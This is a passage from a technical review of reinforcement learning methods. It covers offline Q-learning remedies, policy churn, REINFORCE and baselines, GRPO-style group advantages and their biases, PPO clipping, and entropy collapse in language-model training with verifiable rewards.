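- **Concurrent.** Both agents trained side by side on the same buffer, but only one of them acted. The passive agent did much worse in every trial. Its value estimates diverged, while those of the acting agent stayed stable.
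- **Imitation.** The data came from a trained expert. The offline agent soon switched to actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn.

The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and data. The remaining difference was that only the acting agent's mistakes showed up in the data. Expert data did not protect the learner, presumably because it contains few examples of what bad actions lead to.

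A robot with continuous actions is a hard case because no dataset can cover every action, but the problem also affects agents with a short list of actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing methods on Atari data from a single policy, and the methods did worse than both an online DQN and the policy that produced the data.

### Remedies for untested actions

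Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which restricts the learner to actions that resemble those in the logged data. BCQ trains a generative model of the logged actions. In each state, the model generates several candidates, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ is close to pure imitation with one candidate and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of candidates and the size of the adjustments increase.

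BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the data-collecting policy in every test. In one test, it learned from only 100,000 transitions by an expert that acted at random 30% of the time, and did much better than this noisy expert. Plain imitation was still best on clean expert data. The researchers also prove that when values are stored in a table and the environment is deterministic, a learner restricted to logged actions does at least as well as the data-collecting policy from any state in the data. The proof doesn't cover neural networks or random environments.

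Conservative Q-learning (CQL) still takes the maximum but adds a penalty to the loss. *DiSA-IQL* (2025) describes it as penalizing the values of actions outside the dataset. In the example above, the penalty would lower the estimate for "left" from 5 until "right" had the higher estimate.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never uses the value of an untested action. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes how it learns a separate state value V(s) from the logged actions alone and uses r + γV(s′) as the target for Q. The loss for V is a squared error that penalizes a V below a logged action's value more than a V above it. Suppose the data for state B come from the clumsy policy, which went right 20% of the time. With equal weights, V(B) is the average, 0.6. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 it rises to 2.08, and with 0.99 and 0.01 it is 2.88. As the first weight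 approaches 1, V(B) approaches 3, the value of the best logged action, without IQL taking a maximum over all actions. IQL then trains a policy to imitate the logged actions, with more weight on those whose value exceeds V.

All three methods give up most of the chance of finding a good action that is missing from the data.

CQL and IQL are both still in use, though their popularity doesn't show which method is better. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) compares them on a medical-insurance task, and *DiSA-IQL* adapts IQL to soft robots whose working conditions differ from the training data.

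Avoiding untested actions also doesn't make long tasks easy. In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) report IQL's scores on a benchmark where a simulated four-legged robot walks through mazes. On a scale where 100 means reaching the goal every time, IQL scored 54 and 77 on the two datasets for the smallest maze, 66 and 74 for the medium one, and 42 and 30 for the largest. The lower scores on the largest maze fit Park and colleagues' finding that long chains of bootstrapping limit offline methods.

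### Abrupt changes in behaviour

Choosing the highest value also makes behaviour sensitive to tiny changes in the estimates. If two actions have estimates of 2.01 and 2.00, an update that raises the second by 0.02 makes the agent switch actions. Because a network shares its parameters between states, an update on one batch can switch the chosen action in states that weren't in the batch.

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often a single update changes the network's top-rated action, using states from the replay buffer across 15 Atari games. The top action changed in about 9% of states per update for Double DQN, which used just 32 transitions for each update, and in about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. Over the ten million updates of a typical training run, this adds up to about a million changes of top action per state.

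The researchers asked more than 50 specialists, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take for the highest-valued action to change in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the true number is about one.

Most of these changes don't seem to be improvements. In Pong, the top action still changed in about 5% of states per update late in training, when the agent was arguably playing perfectly. Many choices in a game make little difference, so an agent can keep changing them without losing points. Schaul and colleagues took partly trained agents and changed one part of the learning process at a time. Freezing the data or replacing bootstrapped targets with full returns had little effect on churn, but switching to a linear approximator greatly reduced it. They attribute churn to noisy updates to a deep network in which every update can affect every state.

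Churn might still be useful, because an agent whose preferences keep changing tries many different actions. Schaul and colleagues tested this with four versions of Double DQN:

| | Acts with the current network | Acts with the target network, which changes only every 7,500 updates |
|---|---|---|
| **1% random actions** | Normal performance | Worse in some games |
| **No random actions** | Good performance in many games | Collapse in most games |

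The agent could often do without random actions or without most of the churn, but rarely without both. This is good evidence that churn contributes to exploration, at least on Atari, although all four versions began with a short phase of random exploration. DQN also churns far more than exploration requires, since the agent kept most of the benefit of churn when the researchers refreshed the acting network about once every 1,000 updates.

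Reducing churn can even improve learning. Tang and Berseth penalized changes in the network's values on a batch of stored transitions separate from the one it was training on. In a set of small Atari-like games, Double DQN with the penalty learned faster and reached higher scores. The two results are compatible, since the penalty reduces churn without eliminating it. Tang and Berseth also found churn in PPO and other actor-critic methods, so switching to those methods doesn't get rid of it.

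Churn may also help explain why passive learners fail. If every update changes the preferred action in many states, some of the new choices will be bad. An agent that acts on its own choices soon experiences their results, but Fujimoto's passive agent never did.

### Reading an action-value agent

A developer can give an action-value network any state and get an estimated value for each action. From these values, the developer can see which action the agent will take when it isn't exploring, which action ranks second, and how close the two are. A policy network without a critic outputs action probabilities but doesn't estimate how much each action is worth.

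The ranking comes from one version of the network. If the top two values are close, the next update may change their order, even if the agent's overall score stays the same. Comparing several saved versions shows which rankings are stable. A stable ranking can still be wrong, for instance if one action leads to a state where many actions are overvalued.

The sizes of the estimated values are less reliable than their order. To check the sizes, a developer can run the agent and compare its estimates with the returns it collects, as van Hasselt and colleagues did. This tests only the actions the agent takes. To test an action the agent rejected, the developer has to restart a simulator from the same state, force that action and then let the agent continue. With a fixed dataset and no simulator, neither check is possible for actions that the data don't contain.

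## Adjusting action probabilities from sampled returns

When there are only a few possible actions, the network in a policy-gradient method outputs a number called a logit for each one, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities proportional to exp(logit). For continuous actions, the network usually outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to raise J, the expected return of an episode.

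The obstacle is that J depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. A short derivation removes them. Let τ stand for a complete episode, R(τ) for its return and P(τ) for its probability. As Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, write it out, P(τ) is a product of the starting state's probability, the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each next state. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to θ, and sums over all possible episodes,

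J = Σ P(τ) R(τ)

∇J = Σ ∇P(τ) R(τ) = Σ P(τ) ∇log P(τ) R(τ)

The second step uses the identity ∇log P = ∇P / P. The result is an average over episodes, so the agent can estimate it by playing some. The logarithm also turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms in that sum don't depend on θ, so their gradients are zero. Only the policy's terms remain:

∇J = E[R(τ) · Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)], with the sum over the steps t of the episode

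An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so the return from step t on, Gₜ, can replace R(τ) in each term without changing the average. (Strictly, discounting also multiplies the term for step t by γᵗ, a factor that most implementations leave out.)

REINFORCE turns this formula into an algorithm:

1. Play one or more episodes with the current policy.
2. Compute the return Gₜ that followed each action.
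3. Update θ ← θ + α · Σ Gₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ), where α is the learning rate.
4. Throw the episodes away and start again with the new policy.

The algorithm needs no model because the transition probabilities do not appear in the gradient. It never searches for the best action, since it uses only the probability of the action the agent took. It also doesn't bootstrap, so errors in value estimates can't compound as they do in the deadly triad.

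### When the correct gradient leads away from the better route

In the two-step task, suppose the agent chooses "go" 50% of the time in A and "right" 20% of the time in B. "Go" is then worth 0.54 and "stop" is worth 1, so V(A) = 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.77, and the advantage of "go" is 0.54 − 0.77 = −0.23. On average, REINFORCE makes "go" less likely, even though it can lead to the reward of 3.

A perfect critic would also give −0.23, so the value isn't an estimation error. The update reverses direction only when the probability of "right" exceeds 37%, the break-even point from the first section.

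Whether the agent gets there depends on how quickly B improves compared with how quickly the agent stops visiting it. With separate logits for each state, a small learning rate and exact gradients, the probability of "go" falls from 50% to about 45% and then recovers. If "right" starts at 5%, the probability of "go" falls to about 2% before recovering. If "right" starts at 2%, it falls to about one in a million, so an agent that learns from sampled episodes would practically never see B again.

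Q-learning doesn't have this problem. As long as its data keep including both actions in both states, its estimate for "go" approaches 2.7, however rarely the agent goes right. Bonuses that keep the policy random, covered in a later section, reduce the danger because the agent keeps trying "go" and "right".

### Noise and baselines

Unlike the exact gradients above, sampled gradients can be extremely noisy, even in a task with a single decision. Suppose an agent has two equally likely actions, with rewards of 101 and 100. For a softmax policy, the gradient of log π with respect to the chosen action's logit is 1 minus that action's probability, and with respect to any other action's logit it is minus that other action's probability. The sampled gradient for the first action's logit is therefore 101 × 0.5 = +50.5 if the agent takes the first action, and 100 × (−0.5) = −50 if it takes the second.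 The mean is 0.25, which is in the right direction, but the standard deviation is about 200 times as large. The agent would have to average about 40,000 samples to reduce the standard error to the size of the mean.

Both rewards are positive, so each sample makes whichever action the agent took more likely. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single sample raises the chosen action's logit by about 5 and lowers the other's by about 5. This pushes the chosen action's probability above 99.99%, even though half the time it is the worse action.

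Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 from the payments fixes this. The samples become 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and −0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25, so every sample equals the true gradient. A baseline of 100 is slightly less good, with samples of 0.5 and 0, but the mean is still 0.25. Any baseline leaves the mean alone as long as it doesn't depend on the action, because the gradients of log π average to zero under the policy:

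Σ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = Σ ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0, with sums over the actions

A natural baseline is the state value V(s), since subtracting it from the return gives a sample of the advantage. The agent has to estimate V(s), either by averaging returns or by learning a critic, which a later section covers.

Sampled gradients remain noisy once the policy is nearly settled, even with the exact state value V(s) as the baseline. If the agent takes the better action 99% of the time, the variance of a sampled gradient is about a million times the squared mean without a baseline and 97 times with V(s). The variance stays high because the worse action turns up only about once in 100 samples, and that sample provides nearly all the information.

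Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, calculated this ratio exactly for simple control systems with normally distributed actions. It typically rose as the policy approached the optimum, in some cases without limit. In their linear systems, the best policy is deterministic, and the sampled gradients grow as the spread of the actions shrinks. In one small nonlinear system, trained with small batches and a high learning rate, a single inaccurate step near the optimum made the policy collapse. A larger batch only delayed the collapse, while the exact gradient avoided it, which is strong evidence that sampling noise was the cause. They add that an accurate baseline can keep the ratio from growing without limit in linear systems, but a baseline with a lasting error may not.

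### Credit in long episodes

REINFORCE weights each action by the return that followed it, which also depends on many other actions. If the only reward comes at the end, every action in the episode gets the same credit, apart from discounting.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps with two equally likely actions each, but only one step affects the reward. The right action at that step earns 1 at the end of the episode, and the wrong action earns 0. With a baseline of 0.5, the sampled gradient for the right action's logit is 0.25 in every episode, which is the true gradient. For each of the other 99 steps, the gradient should be 0 but is +0.25 or −0.25 at random. Together these errors are about ten times as large as the signal (√99 ≈ 9.9), and the agent has to average about 100 episodes to reduce them to the size of the signal.

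Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, analysed this effect for language-model agents that take many actions per task. A coding agent's choice of which file to patch can decide the outcome, but whether it runs the whole test suite or just the failing test may hardly matter. Pernot and Retault call the fraction of steps that matter the "decision density". Routine steps add no signal on average, but they add variance in proportion to their number. An estimator that uses the exact value of each state avoids this variance, because the advantage at a routine step is exactly zero.

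Pernot and Retault tested the theory in an artificial maze of doors with a small transformer as the policy. The signal-to-noise ratio was 17.4 times as high with exact state values as with one score per episode when one step in 51 mattered, and 2.3 times as high when every step mattered. The difference in training was much smaller. Training with one score per episode took about twice as many updates as training with state values when one step in 51 mattered, and about the same number when every step did. These counts leave out the extra rollouts used to estimate state values. Pernot and Retault ran no experiments on real language-model agents, so the decision density of actual coding tasks remains unknown.

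The noise therefore depends on more than episode length. In Han and Yang's linear systems, the variance stayed bounded as episodes got longer if the policy damped disturbances, but grew exponentially if disturbances grew over time.

### Groups of answers as a baseline

In language-model training, the prompt is the starting state and a complete answer is the episode, usually with one reward at the end. The model can answer the same prompt several times, so the average reward of those answers can serve as a baseline without a critic.

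*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) sets out the two common versions. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts from each answer's reward the average reward of the other answers. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

GRPO advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

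Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

| Correct answers out of 8 | RLOO: correct | RLOO: wrong | GRPO: correct | GRPO: wrong |
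|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.86 | −0.29 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.57 | −0.57 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.14 | −1.00 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | no wrong answers | 0 | no wrong answers |

Without the division, GRPO would differ from RLOO only by a constant factor of 7/8. Both methods apply an answer's advantage to every token in it, so neither solves the credit problem. GRPO also limits policy changes by clipping, as PPO does.

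*SPEED-RL* (2025) points out that if all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This is common when a prompt is very easy or very hard for the model. The chance is less than 1% for a prompt the model solves half the time, but 66% for one it solves 5% of the time.

Groups are harder to form outside language models. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) grouped episodes from eight parallel copies of classic control tasks. GRPO did about as well as methods that used a running average, a batch average or no baseline. PPO, which has a learned critic, beat them all on every task except CartPole, a short balancing task. But PPO also updated every 128 steps instead of waiting for whole episodes, so the critic may not fully explain why it did better.

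### Biases in GRPO's normalization

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to groups in which most answers are correct or most are wrong. In the table, GRPO's advantages are 1.75 times RLOO's when four answers are correct, but 2.65 times when seven are. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls this a difficulty bias, since it favours very easy and very hard prompts over those the model solves about half the time. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO with large groups in effect maximizes 2 · arcsin(√p) for each prompt instead of the success rate p. The slope of this function is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01 or 0.99, so a gain of one percentage point counts about five times as much near 0.01 or 0.99 as near 0.5.

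The original GRPO loss also divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 gets a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.00058 if it is 1,000. Because of this weaker per-token penalty, the model can gradually produce more long wrong answers.

In 2025, Liu and colleagues identified both biases and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which drops both divisions. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this increases gradient variance. Dropping the divisions also changes the scale of the loss. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the division by the standard deviation shrinks the advantages by nearly a factor of three when one of eight answers is correct, while dropping the division by length increases the loss by a factor of roughly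 1,000 to 30,000. A fair comparison with GRPO therefore requires a learning rate that suits both methods.

DAPO, another 2025 variant, leaves out the groups that give no signal and samples more prompts. But *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the advantages in the remaining groups are biased, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. For example, if the model solves a prompt 90% of the time, the true advantage of a correct answer is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. In groups of eight that contain at least one wrong answer, the reward minus the group mean averages 0.17 for correct answers.

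With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation and discarding uniform groups change how much each prompt counts relative to the others, which a developer might want, but not the average direction of the update for any single prompt. Dividing by length is more worrying because it changes which answers to the same prompt have the most influence.

The normalization can do more harm when rewards are graded. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per group, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 then have the same effect as 0.51 and 0.49. Larger groups help. *SocialRL* (2026) proves, under some regularity conditions, that the error from using a finite group of G answers shrinks in proportion to 1/G, and that very large groups recover the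 true direction of the gradient.

### How close sampled gradients come to the true one

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured the noise in the gradient estimates of PPO and its predecessor TRPO, both with learned critics, on three simulated robots. They approximated the true gradient with ten million state-action pairs and used cosine similarity to compare it with estimates from about 2,000 pairs, the usual number per update. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

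The gradient estimates matched the true gradient poorly, and their similarity to it was sometimes zero or negative. The match worsened as training went on and was worst for the humanoid, the hardest robot to control. One reason is that steps from the same episode aren't independent, so 2,000 state-action pairs may contain only a few independent samples. Yet the agents kept improving. Replacing the critic's estimates with a much more accurate value function reduced the variance considerably. Using the ordinary critic as a baseline reduced it only a little at the usual sample size, but agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

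A policy can improve steadily even when its sampled gradients have low cosine similarity with the true gradient. In the 100-step example above, the sampled gradient from one episode has a similarity of just 0.1, but it always pushes the one logit that affects the return in the right direction. The errors in the other 99 directions largely cancel over many updates and don't affect the return in that task. Negative similarity is a more serious problem, because a small step along such an estimate lowers the expected return.

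More accurate gradients don't guarantee better learning, either. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) repeated the comparison for PPO with different ways of encoding a robot's actions, again estimating the true gradient from ten million samples. On Reacher, a simulated arm task, the configurations that learned better had less accurate gradients. Gradient accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose between designs, since changing the encoding also changes the problem the agent has to solve.

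Gradient estimates for language models are also very noisy. *GradAlign* (2026) chooses training problems by how closely their gradients match the gradient on a validation set. To check these similarity scores, it computed them twice from independently sampled answers by a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.30 with 32 answers per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. Training often uses far fewer than 32 answers per problem, although each update averages over many problems.

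*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) uses a control to distinguish a policy gradient from sampling noise. The control gives every answer an advantage of 1, which makes the true gradient zero for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias, so any gradient measured is noise. With 256 sampled answers, the policy gradient of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, looked no different from this control, but a weak signal emerged with more answers. For a model that generates text through a series of continuous denoising steps, the policy gradient was still indistinguishable from noise at 2,048 answers. A gradient computed by differentiating through the denoising step, with a learned critic in place of the sampled reward, was consistent at 256. That gradient could still be wrong, because an error in the critic would distort every sample in the same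 way.

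## The size of policy updates and the loss of randomness

A policy-gradient agent collects its own data, so a bad update also changes what it learns from next. A supervised learner can recover from a bad update on the next batch, because its training data stays the same. Suppose an agent in the two-step task chooses "go" half the time in A, and a noisy update raises the logit of "stop" by 5. The probability of "go" drops to 0.7%, so the agent reaches B about once in 150 episodes and gets hardly any evidence that could reverse the update.

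A lower learning rate makes such accidents rarer but slows all learning. It is also a crude control, since the same change in parameters can have very different effects on behaviour. Raising a logit by 1 takes an action from 50% to 73%, but from 99% to only 99.6%. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, therefore limits the change in the policy's probabilities instead. Each update solves

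maximize E[π(a | s) / π_old(a | s) · Adv(s, a)], subject to E[KL(π_old ‖ π)] ≤ δ

π_old is the policy that collected the data. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π_old · log(π_old / π), measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. With a limit of δ = 0.01, a policy that splits its choices evenly between two actions can move to about 57% and 43% in one update. The policies within the limit form the "trust region", where the old data should still be a reasonable guide. Enforcing the limit takes second-order calculations, which are slow for large networks.

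### Clipping the importance ratio

The fraction in TRPO's objective is the importance ratio, written ρ below. If the new policy takes an action twice as often as the old one, ρ is 2 and the action gets twice the weight. This weighting lets the learner take several gradient steps on one batch.

PPO, which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, keeps the ratio but replaces the constraint with clipping:

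maximize E[min(ρ · Adv, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Adv)]

With the usual ε of 0.2, the clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that clipping makes the gradient zero if the advantage is positive and the ratio ρ is above 1 + ε, or if the advantage is negative and ρ is below 1 − ε. Otherwise, clipping has no effect.

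Suppose an action had a probability of 40% when the agent sampled it.

| Probability now | Ratio | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | Objective 1.2, no gradient | Objective −1.25, gradient lowers the probability |
| 30% | 0.75 | Objective 0.75, gradient raises the probability | Objective −0.8, no gradient |

In PPO's clipped objective, a sample's gradient becomes zero once the probability of its action has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours. If updates for other samples have moved that probability the wrong way, the sample still has a gradient that can correct it.

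Clipping doesn't strictly limit how far the policy moves. Every ratio is 1 at the start of the first gradient step on a fresh batch, so clipping can't limit that step, however large it is. In later steps, clipping removes a sample's own gradient but doesn't pull its ratio back, and updates for other samples can push the ratio further out.

Clipping also lets common actions gain more probability per batch than rare ones. An action at 80% can rise to 96% before clipping removes its gradient, while an action at 1% can only rise to 1.2%. If each batch raises the rare action's probability by this maximum factor of 1.2, it needs about 22 batches to reach 50%.

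### How a policy commits too early

When an action earns more than the baseline, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it and less likely to try the alternatives. Further successes of the same action then strengthen the preference. The usual measure of the remaining randomness is entropy:

H = −Σ π(a | s) · log π(a | s), with the sum over actions

Two equally likely actions give an entropy of 0.69, a 99–1 split gives 0.056, and a policy certain to choose one action has an entropy of 0. Entropy collapse means the policy becomes nearly deterministic before it has found good behaviour.

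With exact gradients and a separate logit for every action in every state, the agent eventually recovers. Jincheng Mei and colleagues proved in 2020 that, if training covers all the states, softmax policy gradient under these conditions converges to the best policy, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. But the constant in front of 1/t can be enormous, because the gradient for each logit is multiplied by that action's own probability. For example, in a single decision between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, the better action takes about 540 exact updates to reach a probability of 50% if it starts at 1%, and about 50,000 if it starts at 0.01%.

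Sampled updates can make a policy settle on the worse action. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 2, both start at a probability of 50%, and each time the agent takes an action, that action's logit rises by the reward. If the agent takes the worse action three times in a row from the start, that action's probability rises to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. The chance that the agent takes the worse action forever is about 30%.

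This rule is a simplified version of the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient so that learning doesn't stall when the policy is nearly certain. Wesley Chung and colleagues showed in 2021 that sampled natural policy gradient can settle permanently on a worse action. They also showed that two baselines with the same gradient variance can lead to different outcomes, with one encouraging the agent to commit early and the other encouraging it to keep exploring. In the example, a baseline of 1.5 would make the worse action less likely each time the agent took it.

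Plain REINFORCE is safer in this respect. Its steps shrink as an action's probability approaches 100%, so the agent keeps trying the alternatives, though less and less often. Mei and colleagues proved in 2023 that it finds the best action in single-decision tasks, though this could take far longer than any real training run. None of these proofs covers neural networks.

### Entropy and scores in language models

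Much of the recent evidence on entropy comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks a language model's answers, for example against the known solution of a maths problem. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and coding. They took no steps to preserve entropy. In every run the average entropy per token dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while the score rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

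A curve with two coefficients fitted the results closely:

score = −a · exp(H) + b

The coefficients depend on the model and the training data. If a = 0.5 and b = 1, for example, the score is 18% at an entropy of 0.5 and 45% at 0.1, and it can't exceed 50%, because entropy can't fall below 0. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted the scores over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. On the 7-billion-parameter model, three ways of estimating advantages gave the same curve.

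Cui and colleagues concluded that the models improve their performance by losing entropy, and that performance stops improving when little entropy is left. The fit alone can't establish this, because two quantities that both change steadily during training will often fit a smooth curve whether or not one causes the other. Cui and colleagues caution that experiments with other models or off-policy data have shown different patterns.

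*Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) found the same two stages in Qwen2.5-7B: scores rose rapidly while entropy fell, and then scores plateaued. It also found that wrong answers had higher entropy than correct ones, which suggests that part of the early fall in entropy comes from the model learning to avoid errors.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether a model must lose entropy to improve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its level before training. Entropy dipped and then fluctuated around that level, while accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems kept rising and overtook that of the run without the bonus. So a model can improve without a lasting loss of entropy. Cui's curve describes runs without such measures, so this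 result is consistent with it, but it does mean that the model and data alone don't determine the ceiling.

Entropy is also a poor guide to which model is better. In Jin's experiments, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to +0.63 on a test of instruction following, and was weak on most of the maths benchmarks. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared six RLVR methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Entropy fell fastest with GTPO, and was close to zero within the first quarter of training. GTPO still raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 48.6% to 61.0% on the smaller model and from 36.0% to 71.0% on the larger one.

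Yu and colleagues argue that average entropy combines different kinds of randomness. A model might vary its wording, its solution strategy or its mistakes, and only variation in strategy is clearly worth preserving. In all 12 trained models, wrong answers had higher average entropy than correct ones. In comparisons of answers to the same questions, the difference was statistically clear in 10 of the 12. Each method was run only once per model size, so small differences between methods could easily be due to chance.

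### Which updates reduce entropy

Cui and colleagues also derived an approximation for how one policy-gradient step with learning rate α changes the entropy in a state:

change in H ≈ −α · Cov(log π(a | s), π(a | s) · Adv(s, a))

When the policy already prefers the better actions, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Suppose an agent takes one of two actions 80% of the time. If that action is better, each exact update lowers the entropy. If the other action is better, entropy rises until the two are equally likely, then falls. Some loss of entropy is therefore a normal result of learning.

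A few tokens contribute far more than the rest. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance averaged 5.65 for the top 0.02% of tokens and 0.003 for all tokens.

Hao and colleagues sort the updates into four types:

| | Token the model considered likely | Token the model considered unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| **In a correct answer** | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| **In a wrong answer** | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

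The model samples likely tokens more often, so rewarding correct answers mostly lowers entropy and penalizing wrong ones mostly raises it. Entropy collapsed rapidly when Hao and colleagues trained only on correct answers, and stayed high when they trained only on wrong ones. Jin and colleagues also identify tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of collapse.

The two largest checks of the covariance formula seem to disagree. Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation (at most 0.05) between Cui's estimate and the measured entropy changes of individual tokens in three models. Their own formula, which also accounts for clipping and the current entropy at each token, had a correlation of about 0.4. Yu and colleagues found that covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change between successive checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases, with a correlation of 0.97.

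The difference probably comes from what each team put into the formula. Yu's version uses the actual changes in the logits, which determine the entropy change almost by definition if they are small. Cui's team infers those changes from the advantages of sampled tokens, as if each token had its own logit. The combined evidence supports the general mechanism, but not using Cui's estimate to predict what happens at a particular token.

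### Entropy explosion

Measures against entropy collapse can raise entropy too much. One popular measure, "clip-higher", comes from DAPO, the GRPO variant described in the previous section. It raises the upper end of the clipping range from 1.2 to 1.28, so that unlikely tokens in correct answers can gain more probability per batch. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with clip-higher in *Quantile Advantage Estimation* and saw entropy spike between steps 10 and 80. After step 100, entropy remained high and unstable while performance levelled off.

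The increase in entropy didn't add variety where it mattered. Early in training, the model's most uncertain tokens included words such as "wait" and "perhaps", but by step 80 they were mostly formulaic words such as "so" and "let". Answers with negative advantages caused most of the increase, as expected from the table of four update types.

Wu and colleagues report accuracy on AIME 2024 of 32.3% with an upper limit of 1.20, 34.2% with 1.24 and 40.6% with 1.26. They call the effect of tuning the limit marginal, but it is sizeable. Tuning did not remove the later plateau.

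Wu and colleagues propose changing the baseline instead. With their setting of 0.4, the baseline is 0 for prompts that the model solves at most 60% of the time, so only correct answers affect the policy update. For easier prompts the baseline is 1, and only wrong answers affect it. About 80% of answers get an advantage of zero. They report more stable entropy and better single-answer accuracy on several models, which fits Chung's argument that baselines affect exploration as well as variance.

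### Comparing the remedies

The oldest remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the objective. Cui and colleagues found the coefficient hard to tune. Values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 kept it stable without improving scores. A KL penalty for moving away from the original model also stabilized entropy but lowered performance.

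They then proposed two methods that act only on tokens with high covariance. Clip-Cov randomly selects high-covariance tokens, amounting to 0.02% of all tokens, and drops their gradients. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance, 0.2% of all tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Late in training, entropy was more than ten times as high with KL-Cov as with plain GRPO.

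Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, compared most of these remedies on two other base models. The table gives average percentage accuracy across seven maths benchmarks for Cui's experiments and six for Xu's.

| Method | Cui: Qwen2.5-7B | Cui: Qwen2.5-32B | Xu: Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Xu: Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
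| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 45.5 | 44.8 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | not in table | not in table | 47.8 | 48.0 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 49.8 | 49.1 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 50.7 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 50.5 | 50.3 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | not tested | not tested | 50.1 | 50.1 |

(For Clip-Cov and KL-Cov on Qwen3-4B, Xu and colleagues print averages of 48.9 and 49.2, but their six benchmark scores average 50.3 for both methods.)

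Limits on high-covariance tokens do better than clip-higher in all four columns, though only by about a point in Xu's experiments. The method in the last row makes one update per batch, so the importance ratio is always 1 and clipping never acts. Entropy collapsed almost as it did under standard GRPO, which makes eight updates per batch, yet accuracy was about as high as with the two covariance methods. Much of standard GRPO's deficit in this comparison therefore seems to come from its repeated updates rather than from lost entropy, the usual explanation, although the learning rates also differed.

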